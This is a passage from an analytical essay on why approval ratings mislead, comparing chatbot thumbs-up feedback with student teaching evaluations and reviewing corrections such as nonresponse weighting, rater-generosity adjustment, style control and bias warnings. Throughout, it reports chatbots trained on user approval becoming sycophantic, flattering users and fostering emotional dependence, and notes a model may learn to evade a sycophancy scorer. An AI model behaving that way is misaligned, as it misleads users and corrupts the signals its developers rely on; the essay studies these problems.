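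The *Times* account conflicts with OpenAI's statement that nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy during hands-on testing. If the *Times* is right, the testers identified the problem and the company overruled them. If OpenAI is right, the testers had only a vague feeling that something was off, and the company needed a better test as well as more respect for its testers.

OpenAI has since defended watching return rates in *What we’re optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025), which plays down time spent and clicks but treats regular return visits as a sign that people find ChatGPT useful. This view has some merit. People tend to stop using a tool that wastes their time, and a return visit comes later than a thumbs-up, when the user may have found out whether the earlier answer worked.

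But people also come back for other reasons. In the experiment that Cheng, Lee and colleagues published in *Science*, people who got sycophantic advice were more willing to use the AI again. Enrollment is the closest thing to a return rate for a college course, and at Wellesley it dropped by nearly a fifth in the departments that had to lower their grades. So return rates can share the bias of the ratings they are supposed to check. A company also earns money when users return, which gives it a reason to interpret high return rates favorably.

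The most devoted users of GPT-4o show how hard retention is to interpret. When OpenAI announced that it would retire the model on February 13, 2026, 0.1% of ChatGPT users still used it every day, perhaps 100,000 people by Fortune's (2026) estimate. Some were distraught, and one wrote that other models could say "I love you" but only GPT-4o had made them feel it. These people would score very highly on any measure of retention. Some of them may have been much less lonely because of GPT-4o, while others may have been using it in place of people they could have called. A count of daily visits can't distinguish between these two groups.

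The *Times* also found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of them went to the hospital and three died. These cases are a reason to measure harm directly, but they don't show what effect the thumbs reward had, because the April version was available for only a few days and the count covers ChatGPT as a whole.

### What OpenAI has disclosed since

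After the rollback, OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its launch process and to give long-term satisfaction more weight. By August 2025, it said it had "changed how we use feedback", but it did not explain the change.

The *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the safety document OpenAI published with its next major model, reports that the company scored answers for sycophancy and used the score as a reward in training. This broadly resembles the penalty that Shapira and colleagues propose. On a fixed set of test conversations, GPT-4o scored 0.145 (lower is better), GPT-5's fast model 0.052 and its slower reasoning model 0.040. In a random sample of answers to real users from early A/B tests, sycophancy was 69% less common with the fast model among free users and 75% less common among paying users.

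The improvement is over the most recent GPT-4o, which OpenAI had already repaired. The live figures are more persuasive because real users bring up things that a fixed test doesn't cover. But the card gives only the relative drop. A fall of 69% could mean from 10% of answers to about 3%, or from 1% to 0.3%. A model trained against a sycophancy score may also partly learn to avoid what the scorer detects. If OpenAI used a similar scorer to check the results, both scorers could have missed subtler flattery.

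The card also shows that OpenAI was still learning from users. ChatGPT now had a router, which decides which model should answer each question. OpenAI continuously trained the router on signals that included which answers users preferred and when they switched models. The signals also included measured correctness, which doesn't depend on anyone's approval.

Meanwhile, commercial pressure pushed the other way. The Decoder reports that in October 2025 OpenAI restored a warmer tone because users missed GPT-4o's friendliness, and Turley set out to raise daily users by 5% before the end of the year. In December, Altman sent staff a memo asking for "better use of user signals", according to *Wall Street Journal* reporting described in Tangermann's *Details Emerge on Sam Altman’s Panic Sweats*. He also wanted OpenAI at the top of LM Arena, the leaderboard built on the Chatbot Arena votes. Those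 voters favored agreement most strongly when the user was wrong about a moral or personal matter. Better use of user signals could mean correcting for this preference, but the memo's phrase doesn't make clear whether Altman meant that.

OpenAI's later safety documents describe more ways to examine a model's behavior directly. In October 2025, OpenAI updated ChatGPT's default model after working with more than 170 mental health experts, and reported 65% to 80% fewer answers that fell short of its standards for responding to people in distress. Before releasing GPT-5.4 Thinking, it piloted a method that could have been useful in April 2025. It took recent conversations with an earlier model, removed identifying details, had the new model rewrite the last answer in each, and used software to label the results. This lets a company estimate how often a new model will misbehave with actual users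 before releasing it. The pilot covered safety-related behavior in general, but the same procedure would work for sycophancy. But because the new model writes only the final answer, the method would miss a habit that builds up over a long conversation.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) reports that Astra did better than the previous model on tests of emotional reliance for users under 18. The card also states that the model should not encourage users of any age to form exclusive or dependent relationships with it. The tests use unusually difficult conversations, so the scores don't show how often teenagers come to rely on the chatbot in ordinary use.

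## Adjusting ratings after they are collected

A company or university that finds its ratings reward the wrong things could try to correct them instead of throwing them away. Researchers have proposed corrections for three problems: many people don't respond, some raters are more generous or have easier things to rate, and lenient grading raises ratings. Each correction depends on an assumption that the ratings alone can't confirm.

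### Students who don't respond

Missing ratings don't bias a course's average if the students who don't respond would have rated it like those who do. Goos and Salomons (2016) checked this in *Measuring teaching quality in higher education* at a large European university with 28,240 students and 3,329 courses. On average, 45% of a course's students filled in the online form. The records also covered those who didn't, and students with higher grades were more likely to respond and more likely to give high ratings.

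Students who respond may also be keener in ways that no record captures. To estimate this, Goos and Salomons used the timing of the forms. Students received the forms for first-semester courses during the next term, but received those for second-semester courses during the summer break, when fewer responded. If only the keenest students respond on vacation, the ratings collected during term should be slightly lower, because they come from a wider group. The researchers' model uses differences like this to estimate how the students who didn't respond would have rated their courses.

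Under the model, the average rating of 4.74 out of 6 is about 0.13 points too high. That is 28% of a standard deviation between courses, enough to change how courses rank. After correction, courses in the quarter with the lowest response rates fell by an average of 111 places, and those in the quarter with the highest rose by 119. For comparison, assigning ratings at random would move a typical course about 1,100 places.

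These figures depend on first- and second-semester courses being equally good. If second-semester courses were better, the model's estimate of the effect of who responded would include some of the difference in teaching. The ranking exercise also assumes that not responding means the same thing in every course.

Paper forms have a similar problem because they miss students who are not in the room. Wolbring and Treischl (2016) found in *Selection bias in students' evaluation of teaching* that about a third of students were absent during the regular evaluation, and that absence depended partly on the quality of the course. The ratings of a bad course may therefore leave out some of its harshest critics.

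### Weighting the ratings that came in

One standard correction weights each rating by one divided by the chance that the student would respond. If a student had a 25% chance of responding, their rating counts four times, once for the student and three times for similar students who did not respond.

Take a class of 80, rated on a six-point scale:

| Final grade | Students | Responses | Average rating | Weight of each response |
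|---|---|---|---|---|
| A or B | 40 | 30 | 5 | 1.33 |
| C or lower | 40 | 10 | 3 | 4 |

The plain average of the 40 responses is 4.5. With the weights, each group counts as 40 students again and the average is 4.0.

This is right only if the silent students in each row would have given the same ratings as the responders in that row. Suppose the 30 silent students with low grades would have given the course a 2. The true average would then be about 3.6, and the weights would have removed a little over half of the error. Goos and Salomons' results suggest that weighting would remove less of the error at real universities, because the traits they could observe, mainly grades, accounted for only 37% of the bias.

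### When one message in a thousand gets a rating

Weighting is much less reliable for chatbot ratings than for course evaluations. If 45% of students respond and 80% of those are satisfied, between 36% and 91% of the whole class is satisfied. If one chatbot user in a thousand responds and 80% of those are satisfied, the share of all users who are satisfied could be anywhere from 0.08% to 99.98%. A weighted estimate would then depend almost entirely on assumptions about the users who didn't respond.

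Inverse weights also become very unequal. Suppose one in 1,000 chatty answers gets a reaction, but only one in 100,000 technical answers does. If 990 of 1,000 reactions are to chatty answers and ten are to technical ones, the 990 count for 990,000 answers and the ten count for a million. Ten reactions then determine about half the result. If the estimated chance of a reaction to a technical answer is off by a factor of two, so is the weight of those ten reactions. Engineers can cap the largest weights to steady the result, but this brings back some of the bias.

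The direction of the bias can differ too. Course evaluations at Goos and Salomons' university were too high because satisfied students responded more. Dissatisfied users may be the ones who react to a chatbot. If satisfied users only ever give a thumbs-up and dissatisfied users a thumbs-down, then

thumbs-up / thumbs-down = *Q* / (1 − *Q*) × *r*₊ / *r*₋

where *Q* is the share of users who are satisfied, *r*₊ is the chance that a satisfied user reacts, and *r*₋ is the chance that a dissatisfied one does. A company that gets equal numbers of each might have 50% satisfied users who react as often as the others. It might also have 80% satisfied users and a dissatisfied minority that reacts four times as often. The counts are the same in both cases.

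*Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback* (Morandi and Viswanathan, 2026) cites a deployed system where 34% of the feedback was positive but the estimated true quality was 83%. By the formula above, dissatisfied users would have to be more than nine times as likely to react as satisfied ones to produce this gap.

One correction starts by automatically sorting conversations into topics. It then estimates the quality of the answers on each topic and averages these estimates, weighting each topic by its share of all conversations rather than its share of the feedback. If coding makes up half of the conversations but only a tenth of the feedback, it counts for half of the average. For topics with very little feedback, the estimate also draws on ratings from other topics, so that three angry users can't give a whole topic a low score.

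Morandi and Viswanathan tested this correction on a public dataset that GPT-4 had scored for quality, with simulated users who reacted more to some answers than to others. The plain feedback average was off from the true quality by 25 to 43 percentage points. The corrected estimate was off by 4 to 13 points, but only when they supplied rough figures for how often users give a thumbs-up and how heavily thumbs-down outweigh them. Without those figures, every version they tried was off by 22 to 33 points.

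The argument that an operator can get both figures from the feedback channel seems too optimistic. An excess of thumbs-down can mean that unhappy users react more or that the answers are bad, and the operator needs to know which before using the excess to correct the ratings.

A reward model faces the same difficulty with every single answer. *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* proposes training two estimates together: the chance *y* that a user liked an answer and the chance *t* that the user was inclined to react at all. If an answer got no reaction, the chance that the user liked it anyway is

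*y*(1 − *t*) / (1 − *yt*)

Training then uses that probability as the answer's label, whereas Meta's team labeled it 0. Suppose *y* is 70%. If half of users are inclined to react, a missing heart lowers the chance that the user liked the answer to 54%. If only one in a thousand is, it lowers the chance to 69.98%, so a missing heart is almost no evidence about whether the user liked the answer.

The paper proves that this method gives unbiased results if the estimates of *y* and *t* imply the right proportions. But reactions reveal only *y* times *t*, so a well-liked answer that few users are inclined to react to can look the same as a less popular one that more users are inclined to react to. To tell them apart, the model has to rely on patterns across many kinds of answers. The paper's test of the method used simulated reactions.

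A company can avoid most of these problems by choosing the raters itself. Suppose it asks 1,000 randomly selected users whether the last answer satisfied them, and 80% of the 600 who reply say yes. The true share among the 1,000 must be between 48% and 88%, depending on how the other 400 would have answered. That range is wide, but the voluntary reactions were consistent with almost any share. The company also knows which 400 people didn't reply, so it can send them a reminder and see whether the late replies differ from the early ones.

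Such a sample is probably too small to train a reward model on, but the company can use it to estimate how likely satisfied and dissatisfied users are to react. If 80% of the sample is satisfied while only half of the voluntary thumbs are positive, dissatisfied users react about four times as often, so each positive voluntary rating should get about four times the weight of a negative one. The company should repeat the sample for each main type of conversation, since the ratio for coding conversations may not hold for companionship ones.

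Goos and Salomons suggest, but haven't tried, asking students to agree at enrollment to fill in an evaluation form whenever the university randomly picks them. Each student would fill in fewer forms, and the group of raters would be more representative.

### Generous raters

Suppose Ana gives teacher X a 5 and teacher Y a 4, while Ben gives Y a 3 and teacher Z a 4. Ana rated Y a point higher than Ben did. If she is simply a point more generous, Ben's 4 for Z is equivalent to Ana's 5 for X, and X and Z are equally good.

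With enough students and teachers in common, a computer can solve thousands of these comparisons at once. Ayllón, Lefgren and colleagues (2025), in *‘Sorting’ Out Gender Discrimination and Disadvantage*, did so with 263,460 evaluations from the University of Girona in Spain. Their basic model is

rating = teacher's effect + student's generosity + features of the class + remainder

To measure gender bias as well, they fitted the model separately to male and female teachers, which gave each student two generosity scores. The difference between the scores shows whether a student favors men more than other students do, but not whether students as a whole are biased, because the model would fit equally well if all the women taught slightly worse.

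Most students rate only a few teachers, so luck accounts for much of the difference between their scores. Ayllón and colleagues therefore split the teachers at random into two halves and estimated each student's generosity twice, once from each half. Luck in one half is unrelated to luck in the other, so whatever the two estimates share should reflect real differences between students. By this method, a student one standard deviation more generous than average rates the same teacher 0.34 standard deviations higher. The same figure for bias is 0.21.

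Real differences between students make up about half of the raw variation in generosity but only about an eighth of the raw variation in bias. This probably explains much of why ratings from earlier years predicted students' generosity in 2021 better than their bias. After the researchers shrank the estimates to allow for luck, the predictions of generosity were right on average, with a coefficient of 0.99 where 1 is ideal. The coefficient for bias was 0.49, so students differed in bias only about half as much as predicted.

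The differences in generosity are large enough to affect careers. Among female teachers whose students were in the least generous quarter, 29% had overall ratings in the bottom quarter, compared with 17% of those with the most generous students. When Ayllón and colleagues subtracted the predicted generosity of each teacher's students, the two groups had nearly the same spread of ratings. The method was less reliable in some other years and at a university in Colombia, but it still narrowed the gap.

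The correction has two main limits. First, Girona's students seldom take courses outside their field, so the researchers fitted separate models for 20 groups of subjects and can't tell whether economists teach badly or have students who rate harshly. Second, if students choose teachers who suit them, the teacher gets credit for a good match. The researchers checked this by comparing required courses with the rest and found that students' generosity was nearly identical, which suggests that choice made little difference.

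A company can estimate user effects in the same way. Suppose one user, who mostly role-plays, gives a heart to 10% of answers, and another, who mostly asks about code, gives a heart to 1%. A reward model trained on the pooled reactions may score role-play answers higher only because the people who ask for them give hearts more often. Comparing each reaction with the user's own usual rate removes that error. In a randomized test of two chatbot versions, both versions get equally generous users on average, so the correction would only make the result more precise.

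Subtracting each user's average is riskier for a chatbot company than for a university. Girona's students each rated several teachers, and other students rated the same ones, but if everyone uses the same version of a chatbot, they have rated only that version. A user who never gives hearts may be hard to please, or may write in a language that the chatbot handles badly. In the second case, subtracting the user's average would hide the chatbot's failure. To tell these cases apart, the company needs users to try different versions, ideally assigned at random. It also needs enough reactions from each user, and most users leave very few.

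### Easier classes and easier prompts

The students in a class can also affect their teacher's ratings. In *Classroom Composition Affects Teacher Performance Ratings*, Delgado and Sartain (2026) followed more than 10,000 Chicago schoolteachers for up to five years. They scored each class on its students' earlier test scores, grades, attendance, suspensions and repeated years, then compared each teacher's ratings across different years at the same school.

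When a teacher's class was one standard deviation better on this index, the principals and assistant principals who observed lessons rated the teacher 0.07 standard deviations higher. In the middle grades, where students also answered surveys, both observers' and students' ratings rose by roughly 0.13 to 0.15. A good class had almost no relation to the teacher's ratings in earlier or later years, so teachers' improvement over time doesn't explain the higher ratings. Value added, which measures how much students learned relative to what was expected, was slightly lower in years with better classes. This suggests that the raters were giving teachers credit for their students.

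Delgado and Sartain simulated two corrections. The first ranks teachers only against others whose classes are in the same half of the index. The second predicts each teacher's rating from the class and keeps the difference between the actual and predicted ratings. Black teachers in Chicago tend to have classes with lower earlier results. When the researchers adjusted observers' ratings, Black teachers gained 7 percentile points relative to White teachers under the first correction and 8 under the second. Adjusting the student surveys changed the rankings very little.

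The second correction probably removes too much. Its prediction is based on comparing different teachers, among whom a class one standard deviation better goes with an observer rating 0.17 higher, even after allowing for students' race, income and other characteristics. For the same teacher across different years, the difference was 0.07. Some of the extra 0.10 may exist because better teachers get easier classes, and the correction would remove that part of their ratings. Delgado and Sartain warn of this. An adjustment based on the 0.07 would be safer but would change ratings less.

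For a chatbot, the equivalent of an easy class is an easy prompt. A version that mostly writes birthday messages will get better ratings than one that mostly handles tax questions. A company can avoid this bias by giving both versions the same mix of prompts. If it has only old logs, it can compare ratings within each type of prompt.

Prompt difficulty matters less in the last step of training. Meta's software compared four answers to the same prompt, so anything that raised all four scores equally made no difference. The problem arises earlier, when the reward model learns to attribute to the answer a rating that the situation caused. For example, users gave hearts to Meta's goodbye messages more because the conversation was ending than because of the wording. Comparing those messages only with others sent to departing users might have kept the reward model from learning to score goodbyes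 highly.

The adjustment should use only facts settled before the chatbot answered, such as the user's own farewell. If the company instead treats every user whose conversation ended as departing, it includes those who left because the chatbot said goodbye. Delgado and Sartain followed this rule when they described classes by the previous year's results, since the current teacher could have influenced this year's. Adjusting for course grades breaks the rule, because the teacher being rated helps to produce them.

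### Two courses and their grades

Lenient grading probably raises ratings, so a university might want to subtract its effect. Consider two courses with four students each:

| | Grades | Ratings | Average rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Course 1 | C, C, B, A | 3, 3, 4, 5 | 3.75 |
| Course 2 | B, A, A, A | 3.5, 4.5, 4.5, 4.5 | 4.25 |

Course 2's average rating is half a point higher than course 1's, but course 1 is rated half a point higher at each grade that both courses awarded. The A student in course 1 gave a 5, while the A students in course 2 all gave 4.5. The B student in course 1 gave a 4, and the B student in course 2 gave a 3.5. Course 1 has the lower average only because more of its students got low grades.

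Comparing within grades has two weaknesses. It ignores any grade that appears in only one course, here the two Cs. With many courses, little may be left to compare. At Indiana University Bloomington in spring 2020, A was the only grade that appeared in all 31 statistics courses. The comparison also assumes that an A raises a rating by the same amount in both courses, but an A from a teacher who gives few of them might please a student more.

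### Using only the order of the grades

Wang, Stelmakh and colleagues (2020), in *Debiasing Evaluations That are Biased by Evaluations*, make a weaker assumption. They treat each rating as the sum of the course's quality, a bias and random noise, and assume only that a student with a higher grade has at least as much upward bias as a student with a lower one. Two students with the same grade can have different biases.

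Order alone turns out to allow a wide range of answers. If there is no noise, each bias is the rating minus the course's quality. Here are three of the possibilities for the two courses, with the biases set to average zero:

| Quality of course 1 minus course 2 | Bias with a C | Bias with a B (course 1, course 2) | Bias with an A (course 1, course 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | −0.75 | 0.25, −0.75 | 1.25, 0.25 |
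| 0.5 | −1.25 | −0.25, −0.25 | 0.75, 0.75 |
| 1.5 | −1.75 | −0.75, 0.25 | 0.25, 1.25 |

In every row, no C student has more upward bias than a B student, and no B student has more than an A student. This order holds for any true gap from −0.5 to 1.5, but not outside that range. For instance, if course 1 were worse by more than 0.5, its C students would have more upward bias than the B student in course 2. Because the range includes both negative and positive gaps, the order doesn't determine which course is better. The middle row is the within-grade comparison, where students with equal grades have equal bias.

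To choose among the possibilities, Wang and colleagues look for the qualities and biases that minimize

sum of (rating − quality − bias)² + *w* × sum of bias²

while keeping the biases in order. The first part is small when the qualities and biases fit the ratings well. The second part penalizes large biases, and *w* sets the strength of the penalty. If *w* is extremely large, all the biases shrink to zero and the method returns the ordinary averages. If *w* is zero, it attributes as much of the variation as it can to bias, and picks the smallest biases that fit equally well.

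For the two courses above, the method gives −0.5 whatever the value of *w*. This is also the gap between the ordinary averages, so the method makes no correction to these eight ratings. Ordinary averages always leave the smallest squared differences to explain, and in this example those differences happen to fit the order.

It can do better in large classes. With a hundred B students in each course, the biases of both groups should cover much the same range, so the two courses can't differ as freely as in the table. Wang and colleagues prove that if bias is the only disturbance and each course has a fair share of every grade, the estimates with *w* at zero approach the true qualities as classes grow. They also show that ordinary averages can put two courses in the wrong order more than 99% of the time under such conditions. The proofs assume that everyone's bias comes from the same bell curve,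 whichever course they took.

Nobody knows in advance how much of the variation is bias, so the researchers choose the value of *w* that best predicts ratings left out of the fit. They order the students in each course by grade, pair neighbors and set aside one rating from each pair at random. They then fit the model to the remaining ratings with various values of *w* and predict each missing rating from the course's estimated quality and the bias of the nearest student in the grade order.

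In simulations, this method beat ordinary averages when ratings contained bias and the courses gave very different grades. When the ratings contained only noise, it did somewhat worse, because it sometimes found bias that wasn't there. When the ratings contained both bias and noise, the simpler within-grade comparison did better in a test with two grades.

Wang and colleagues also used real grades from ten sections of a business statistics course at Indiana, with about 50 students per section. Their method was slightly more accurate than the within-grade comparison with the full range of grades from A+ to F. With only pass or fail grades, both methods got worse as bias increased. But the researchers simulated the ratings from their own model, so we can't tell from this test whether the corrected ratings would be closer to what students learned.

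They recommend using the method alongside ordinary averages and looking further when the two disagree. That is sensible, but agreement isn't always reassuring. In the two-course example, the two agree because the method had too little information.

### When the correction removes good teaching

Suppose the two courses enrolled four equally matched pairs of students, with one student from each pair in each course. With an average teacher, the pairs would have earned C, C, B and A. The students in course 1 earned those grades, while those in course 2 learned more and earned B, A, A and A. The fair comparison is between the ratings from matched students, with course 1 listed first: 3 and 3.5, 3 and 4.5, 4 and 4.5, 5 and 4.5. Course 2 is ahead by an average of half a point, the same as the difference between the ordinary averages.

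The same eight ratings could result from lenient grading in course 2, in which case course 1 may be better, or from better teaching in course 2, in which case it deserves its lead. If the teaching was better, comparing ratings within each grade gives the wrong answer, because it matches a weak student who learned a lot in course 2 with a stronger student who learned less in course 1. This is called over-correction, because the adjustment removes real quality along with the bias.

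It can make a rating worse than useless. Suppose that average grades differ between teachers partly because of learning and partly because of leniency, that the two vary equally, and that they are unrelated. Suppose also that

rating = 0.3 × learning + 0.5 × leniency

A statistician who sees only grades and ratings will find that each extra unit of grade goes with 0.4 more in the rating, halfway between the two. Subtracting 0.4 times the grade leaves

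adjusted rating = −0.1 × learning + 0.1 × leniency

The original rating at least rose when students learned more. The adjusted one falls, and it still rewards leniency.

To avoid this, a university has to measure leniency separately from learning. If all sections take the same exam and someone else marks it, the university can predict each section's grades from the exam. A teacher whose grades are higher than predicted is lenient, and the adjustment should use only that excess. The university should also estimate the size of the adjustment from a change in grading that had nothing to do with learning. The Wellesley results, for example, imply that ratings fall by about 0.65 points when grades fall by one point, although resentment of the grade cap may have inflated that figure.

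Lowering a chatbot's ratings when it agrees with the user carries the same risk, since raters often prefer an agreeable answer because the user is right. A company that penalized all agreement would train its chatbot to dispute users' correct claims. Shapira and colleagues' correction avoids this only if the company can check the user's claim, much as the grade correction needs a common exam.

### Length and style

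Length is the easiest feature of an answer to correct for, because a computer can count it. When raters choose between two answers, the analyst can add length to the usual formula:

probability that A is preferred to B = σ(*q*(A) − *q*(B) + *γ* × (length of A − length of B))

Here *q* is an answer's appeal apart from its length, and *γ* is the appeal of extra length, estimated from many comparisons. Suppose one chatbot wins 60% of its comparisons with another, a lead of about 0.4 inside σ. If its longer answers account for 0.3 of that lead, it would win about 53% at equal length. Analysts can add terms for headings, lists and bold type in the same way. On the Chatbot Arena leaderboard, this adjustment is called style control.

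Ratings can also be corrected earlier, in the reward model itself. In 2025, Meta's team controlled for length there, which kept the chatbot from becoming wordier but not from becoming more effusive. Correcting for one feature doesn't prevent training from increasing others that raise ratings.

The other approach is to remove the feature before anyone scores the answer, as the Microsoft researchers did with document formatting in 2026. This is cleaner than subtracting the feature's effect, because the effect doesn't have to be estimated. It works for headings but not for warmth or length, which can't be removed without rewriting the answer.

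All three approaches can over-correct. Sharma and colleagues' reward model usually scored a correction above a persuasive falsehood only if the correction explained the mistake. The explanation makes a correction useful, but it also makes it longer. If a company removes all credit for length, it may bring the scores of brief and explained corrections closer together and lose a preference for explanation that it wanted to keep.

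Subtracting a fixed amount also can't repair a rating that has become less sensitive to quality. In the earlier example, warmth added an average of 11 percentage points to approval. Taking 11 points off every warm answer gives this:

| | Plain | Warm, before | Warm, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | 70% | 76% | 65% |
| Wrong answer | 50% | 66% | 55% |

Warm answers no longer have an advantage on average. But warm wrong answers still score higher than plain wrong ones, warm correct answers now score lower than plain correct ones, and the gap between correct and wrong warm answers is still 10 points. To fix this, the company would need to know which answers were wrong, and if it knew that, it could reward correctness directly.

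More data doesn't always help. Biechy, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Observation to Intervention*, prove this for a simple case in which a user repeatedly chooses among options and learns from how well each seems to work. Suppose an option works 60% of the time, but the user mistakes a quarter of its failures for successes, so it seems to work 70% of the time. An observer who sees only the user's choices can't distinguish this user from one who judges every outcome correctly and whose option works 70% of the time, however long the observer watches.

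Biechy and colleagues show that an observer can detect confirmation bias, where people discount bad results more the surer they are, by making an option fail several times in a row. An unbiased user will give up on the option, while a biased one will carry on. A company could hardly run this test on people who rely on its advice. With a fixed bias, even this test can fail, and the observer would have to find out separately how often the option works.

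## Changing what is asked and when

Most corrections to finished ratings need information that the ratings don't contain, such as how much students learned or whether an answer was true. A university or company may do better to collect different ratings. It can ask about something raters can observe, warn them about a known bias, or wait to ask until they have seen the outcome.

### Asking what students experienced

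In June 2026, the Cal Poly Academic Senate endorsed a committee's plan to stop asking students whether their instructor was "educationally effective" and to ask about the climate of the class instead. The new questions would cover whether the instructor treated students with respect, applied expectations consistently and was available for help. They would also cover whether the parts of the course seemed connected, and whether the class encouraged participation and took account of students' differences. So far, the committee has drafted only sample questions.

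The committee started from a published list of seven dimensions of good teaching. It kept only those that mattered for personnel decisions and that students could judge without expertise and with little bias. Only class climate qualified. Students lack the knowledge to judge a course's goals or methods, and students in a single course can't see how a teacher mentors others or has improved over the years. The committee also rejected questions about how much students had learned, because the Harvard physics students felt they had learned less in the class where they learned more.

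The point about expertise is sound, since students know better than anyone whether they could get help when they needed it. The claim about bias is weaker. The committee reasons that reports of experience must be less biased because students don't have to judge the teaching, but it offers no experiment comparing the two kinds of question. Its own evidence also includes a counterexample. In MacNell's online course, students gave the teacher they believed was a man higher marks for promptness, even though they could have checked the dates.

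Specific questions can also be biased in different directions. *Reducing discrimination in the field* (Boring and Philippe, 2021) describes earlier ratings at a French university where women scored higher on preparation and organization, while men scored higher on class leadership and contributing to students' intellectual development. If students expect women to be warm, they may mark down a woman who shows them only as much regard as her male colleagues do. Six questions about climate could therefore replace one overall bias with several smaller ones.

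A question with a checkable answer, such as how many days students waited to get their midterms back, should leave less room for this. Most of Cal Poly's topics don't suit such questions. One of the committee's example questions is whether the learning environment was responsive to all students, which requires each student to judge on behalf of classmates.

The evidence closest to a test of specific wording is about written comments. The committee voted five to three against dropping them, then agreed to tie each comment box to a particular aspect of the class. It cites Owen, De Bruin and Wu (2024), who found that structured prompts made comments more specific and constructive but did not reduce the penalty for women. Specific questions may likewise make ratings more useful to the teacher without making them fairer.

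Even an unbiased report on class climate wouldn't measure learning. A department could use it to find out that nobody can contact a certain teacher, but would need other evidence to tell whether that teacher's students can do calculus.

### Specific questions about an AI answer

A company can replace a single thumbs-up or thumbs-down with specific questions in the same way. *From User Behaviors to Satisfaction Judgments* (2026) describes a form for rating AI overviews, the AI-written summaries that appear with search results. Users rate their satisfaction from 1 to 5 and then tick reasons. One user searched for a conference poster layout, looked at the overview, and searched again for a two-column poster and a color scheme. This user ticked "Too Verbose" but not "Not What I Wanted". The developers could not have learned from a thumbs-down alone whether to shorten the answer or change its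 content.

The overall rating determines which reasons the form shows. Users who give a 4 or 5 see only reasons for satisfaction, so someone who liked an answer can't report that it was too long. Asking the specific questions first would avoid this.

By the Cal Poly committee's reasoning, a company should ask users only about what they can observe, such as whether an answer was clear or addressed their question. Unless they had checked, users asked whether an answer was accurate would be guessing, much like students asked whether an instructor was effective. It would be better to ask whether they checked the answer and what they found, or whether the code ran.

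The Dr. Fox research suggests that precise questions can help users recognize an empty answer, since most students who liked the nonsensical lecture admitted, when asked, that it had taught them nothing. But such questions can't supply knowledge that users lack, and the Harvard students misjudged their learning even when asked about it directly.

The search study used the reasons people ticked to check a model that infers from behavior why users are satisfied or dissatisfied. This tested the model's inferences, not whether specific questions produce more valid ratings. To test that, a company could show people answers it knows to be right or wrong, ask half of the people for a thumbs up or down and the other half the specific questions, and see which form better separates the right answers from the wrong ones.

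### Warning students about bias

A university can also keep its questions and add a warning. Peterson, Biederman and colleagues tried this in 2018 in four large introductory courses at Iowa State University, two taught by women and two by men (*Mitigating gender bias in student evaluations of teaching*, 2019). They gave a random half of the students in each course a form with an extra passage. In it, they told students that unconscious bias leads students to rate women and instructors of color lower than white men, even when the teaching is the same, and asked them to resist stereotypes and focus on the course.

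The passage raised the women's average ratings by 0.41 points out of 5 for the instructor, 0.30 for teaching effectiveness and 0.51 for the course. The men's ratings hardly changed. These are large gains from a short passage, but they come from 159 ratings of just two women. Peterson and colleagues also had no measure of how well anyone taught. Because the passage told students which teachers usually get too low a rating, some may have added points to compensate for other people's bias. The researchers doubted the effect would last if every form carried the passage.

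*Mitigating implicit bias in student evaluations* (Genetin, Chen and colleagues, 2022) failed to replicate the result with a larger sample at Ohio State University. One group saw the same message, another saw a reminder of how much ratings matter to instructors, and a third saw both. According to a summary in *Gender Bias in Student Evaluations of Teaching* (Ayllón and Zamora, 2025), only the reminder on its own helped, and only for women from racial or ethnic minorities.

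Boring and Philippe's experiment suggests that the content of an anti-bias message matters. It covered about 1,570 first-year students on seven campuses of the French university. Students on two campuses got no email. Students on three others got an email asking them not to discriminate, which had no significant effect. On the last two, the email also reported that the university's own students, especially men, had rated women teachers lower even though their classes did equally well on final exams. This email raised women's ratings by about 0.30 points on a four-point scale, with a plausible range from 0.08 to 0.52. Men's ratings did not change significantly.

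The women whose students learned more seem to have gained the most. This is encouraging because a message that added points for every woman would not make ratings a better measure of good teaching. The main weakness is that the result depends heavily on Paris, which had 657 of the 788 students on the two campuses that got the email with the data.

The effect also spread to students on those campuses who did not receive the email. Boring and Philippe think students discussed the email with one another, and that these conversations probably helped it work.

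Telling a group that it is biased can backfire, however. Ayllón and Zamora randomly divided all 14,164 students due to rate courses at the University of Girona into three groups, one of which got no video. Another group was invited to watch a video about unconscious bias in general. These students rated male teachers 0.07 points lower on a five-point scale and women about the same as before, which narrowed the gap. The last group was invited to watch a video saying that women get lower ratings for equally good teaching, and that the bias often comes from male students. The men in this group rated women 0.13 points lower than men who got no video. The reaction was strongest in education, psychology and nursing, where men were a small minority.

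These averages include many students who never watched. The two videos had 1,238 views among 9,433 invited students. If each view was by a different student who then filled in the form, 40% of respondents had watched. If men also watched as often as women and the invitation alone had no effect, the drop among male viewers would be about 0.3 points.

Warnings about accent bias have also had mixed results. In two laboratory experiments by Sosa-Herrera and colleagues (2026), students heard a short lecture in either a Mandarin or an American accent. Student Voice AI's *Accent bias in evaluations despite no detected learning difference* (2026) reports that the Mandarin-accented instructor got lower ratings in both experiments, although a multiple-choice test showed no significant difference in learning. A brief warning reduced the gap in the first experiment but was less effective in the second,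 which used a different lecture and a more diverse group of students.

Cal Poly's committee cites Boring and Philippe in recommending a warning at the top of its new form. The successful French email gave students their own university's results, but the committee's draft warning says only that research has found that gender, race and accent can influence students' responses. That makes it more like the Iowa State message, which failed at Ohio State. Cal Poly could test the warning by giving it to a random half of its students.

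### Would a warning work for chatbot users?

A company could put a similar warning beside the thumbs-up button, for example that people tend to prefer answers that agree with them. The warning only needs to reach users who rate answers, and few do. In *Reading Between the Lines* (2025), a study of the AI coding assistant Cider Chat, developers rated only about 0.6% of the turns in their conversations. But students fill in a form once a term, while a user can rate an answer in a second and would soon stop noticing a warning that appears every time. If the warning made some people less likely to rate, it would also change whose opinions the company collects.

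Users would also find the warning hard to follow. Students who learn that women get unfairly low ratings know which way to adjust their own, but users who learn that people favor agreement still have to work out whether an answer agrees with them because they are right. Trying to be fair won't tell users that a belief of theirs is false, and it might lead others to mark down answers that rightly agree with them. Chatbot users are also less likely than students on a small campus to discuss the warning with one another.

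A standing warning is therefore unlikely to have much effect on large numbers of users. It may work better for paid raters, who judge many answers and can practice on ones the company has already checked. In either case, the company should check whether the gap between the ratings of correct and incorrect answers widens. Lower ratings for agreeable answers would not be enough to show that the warning worked, because raters might have become suspicious of all agreement.

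### Asking again later

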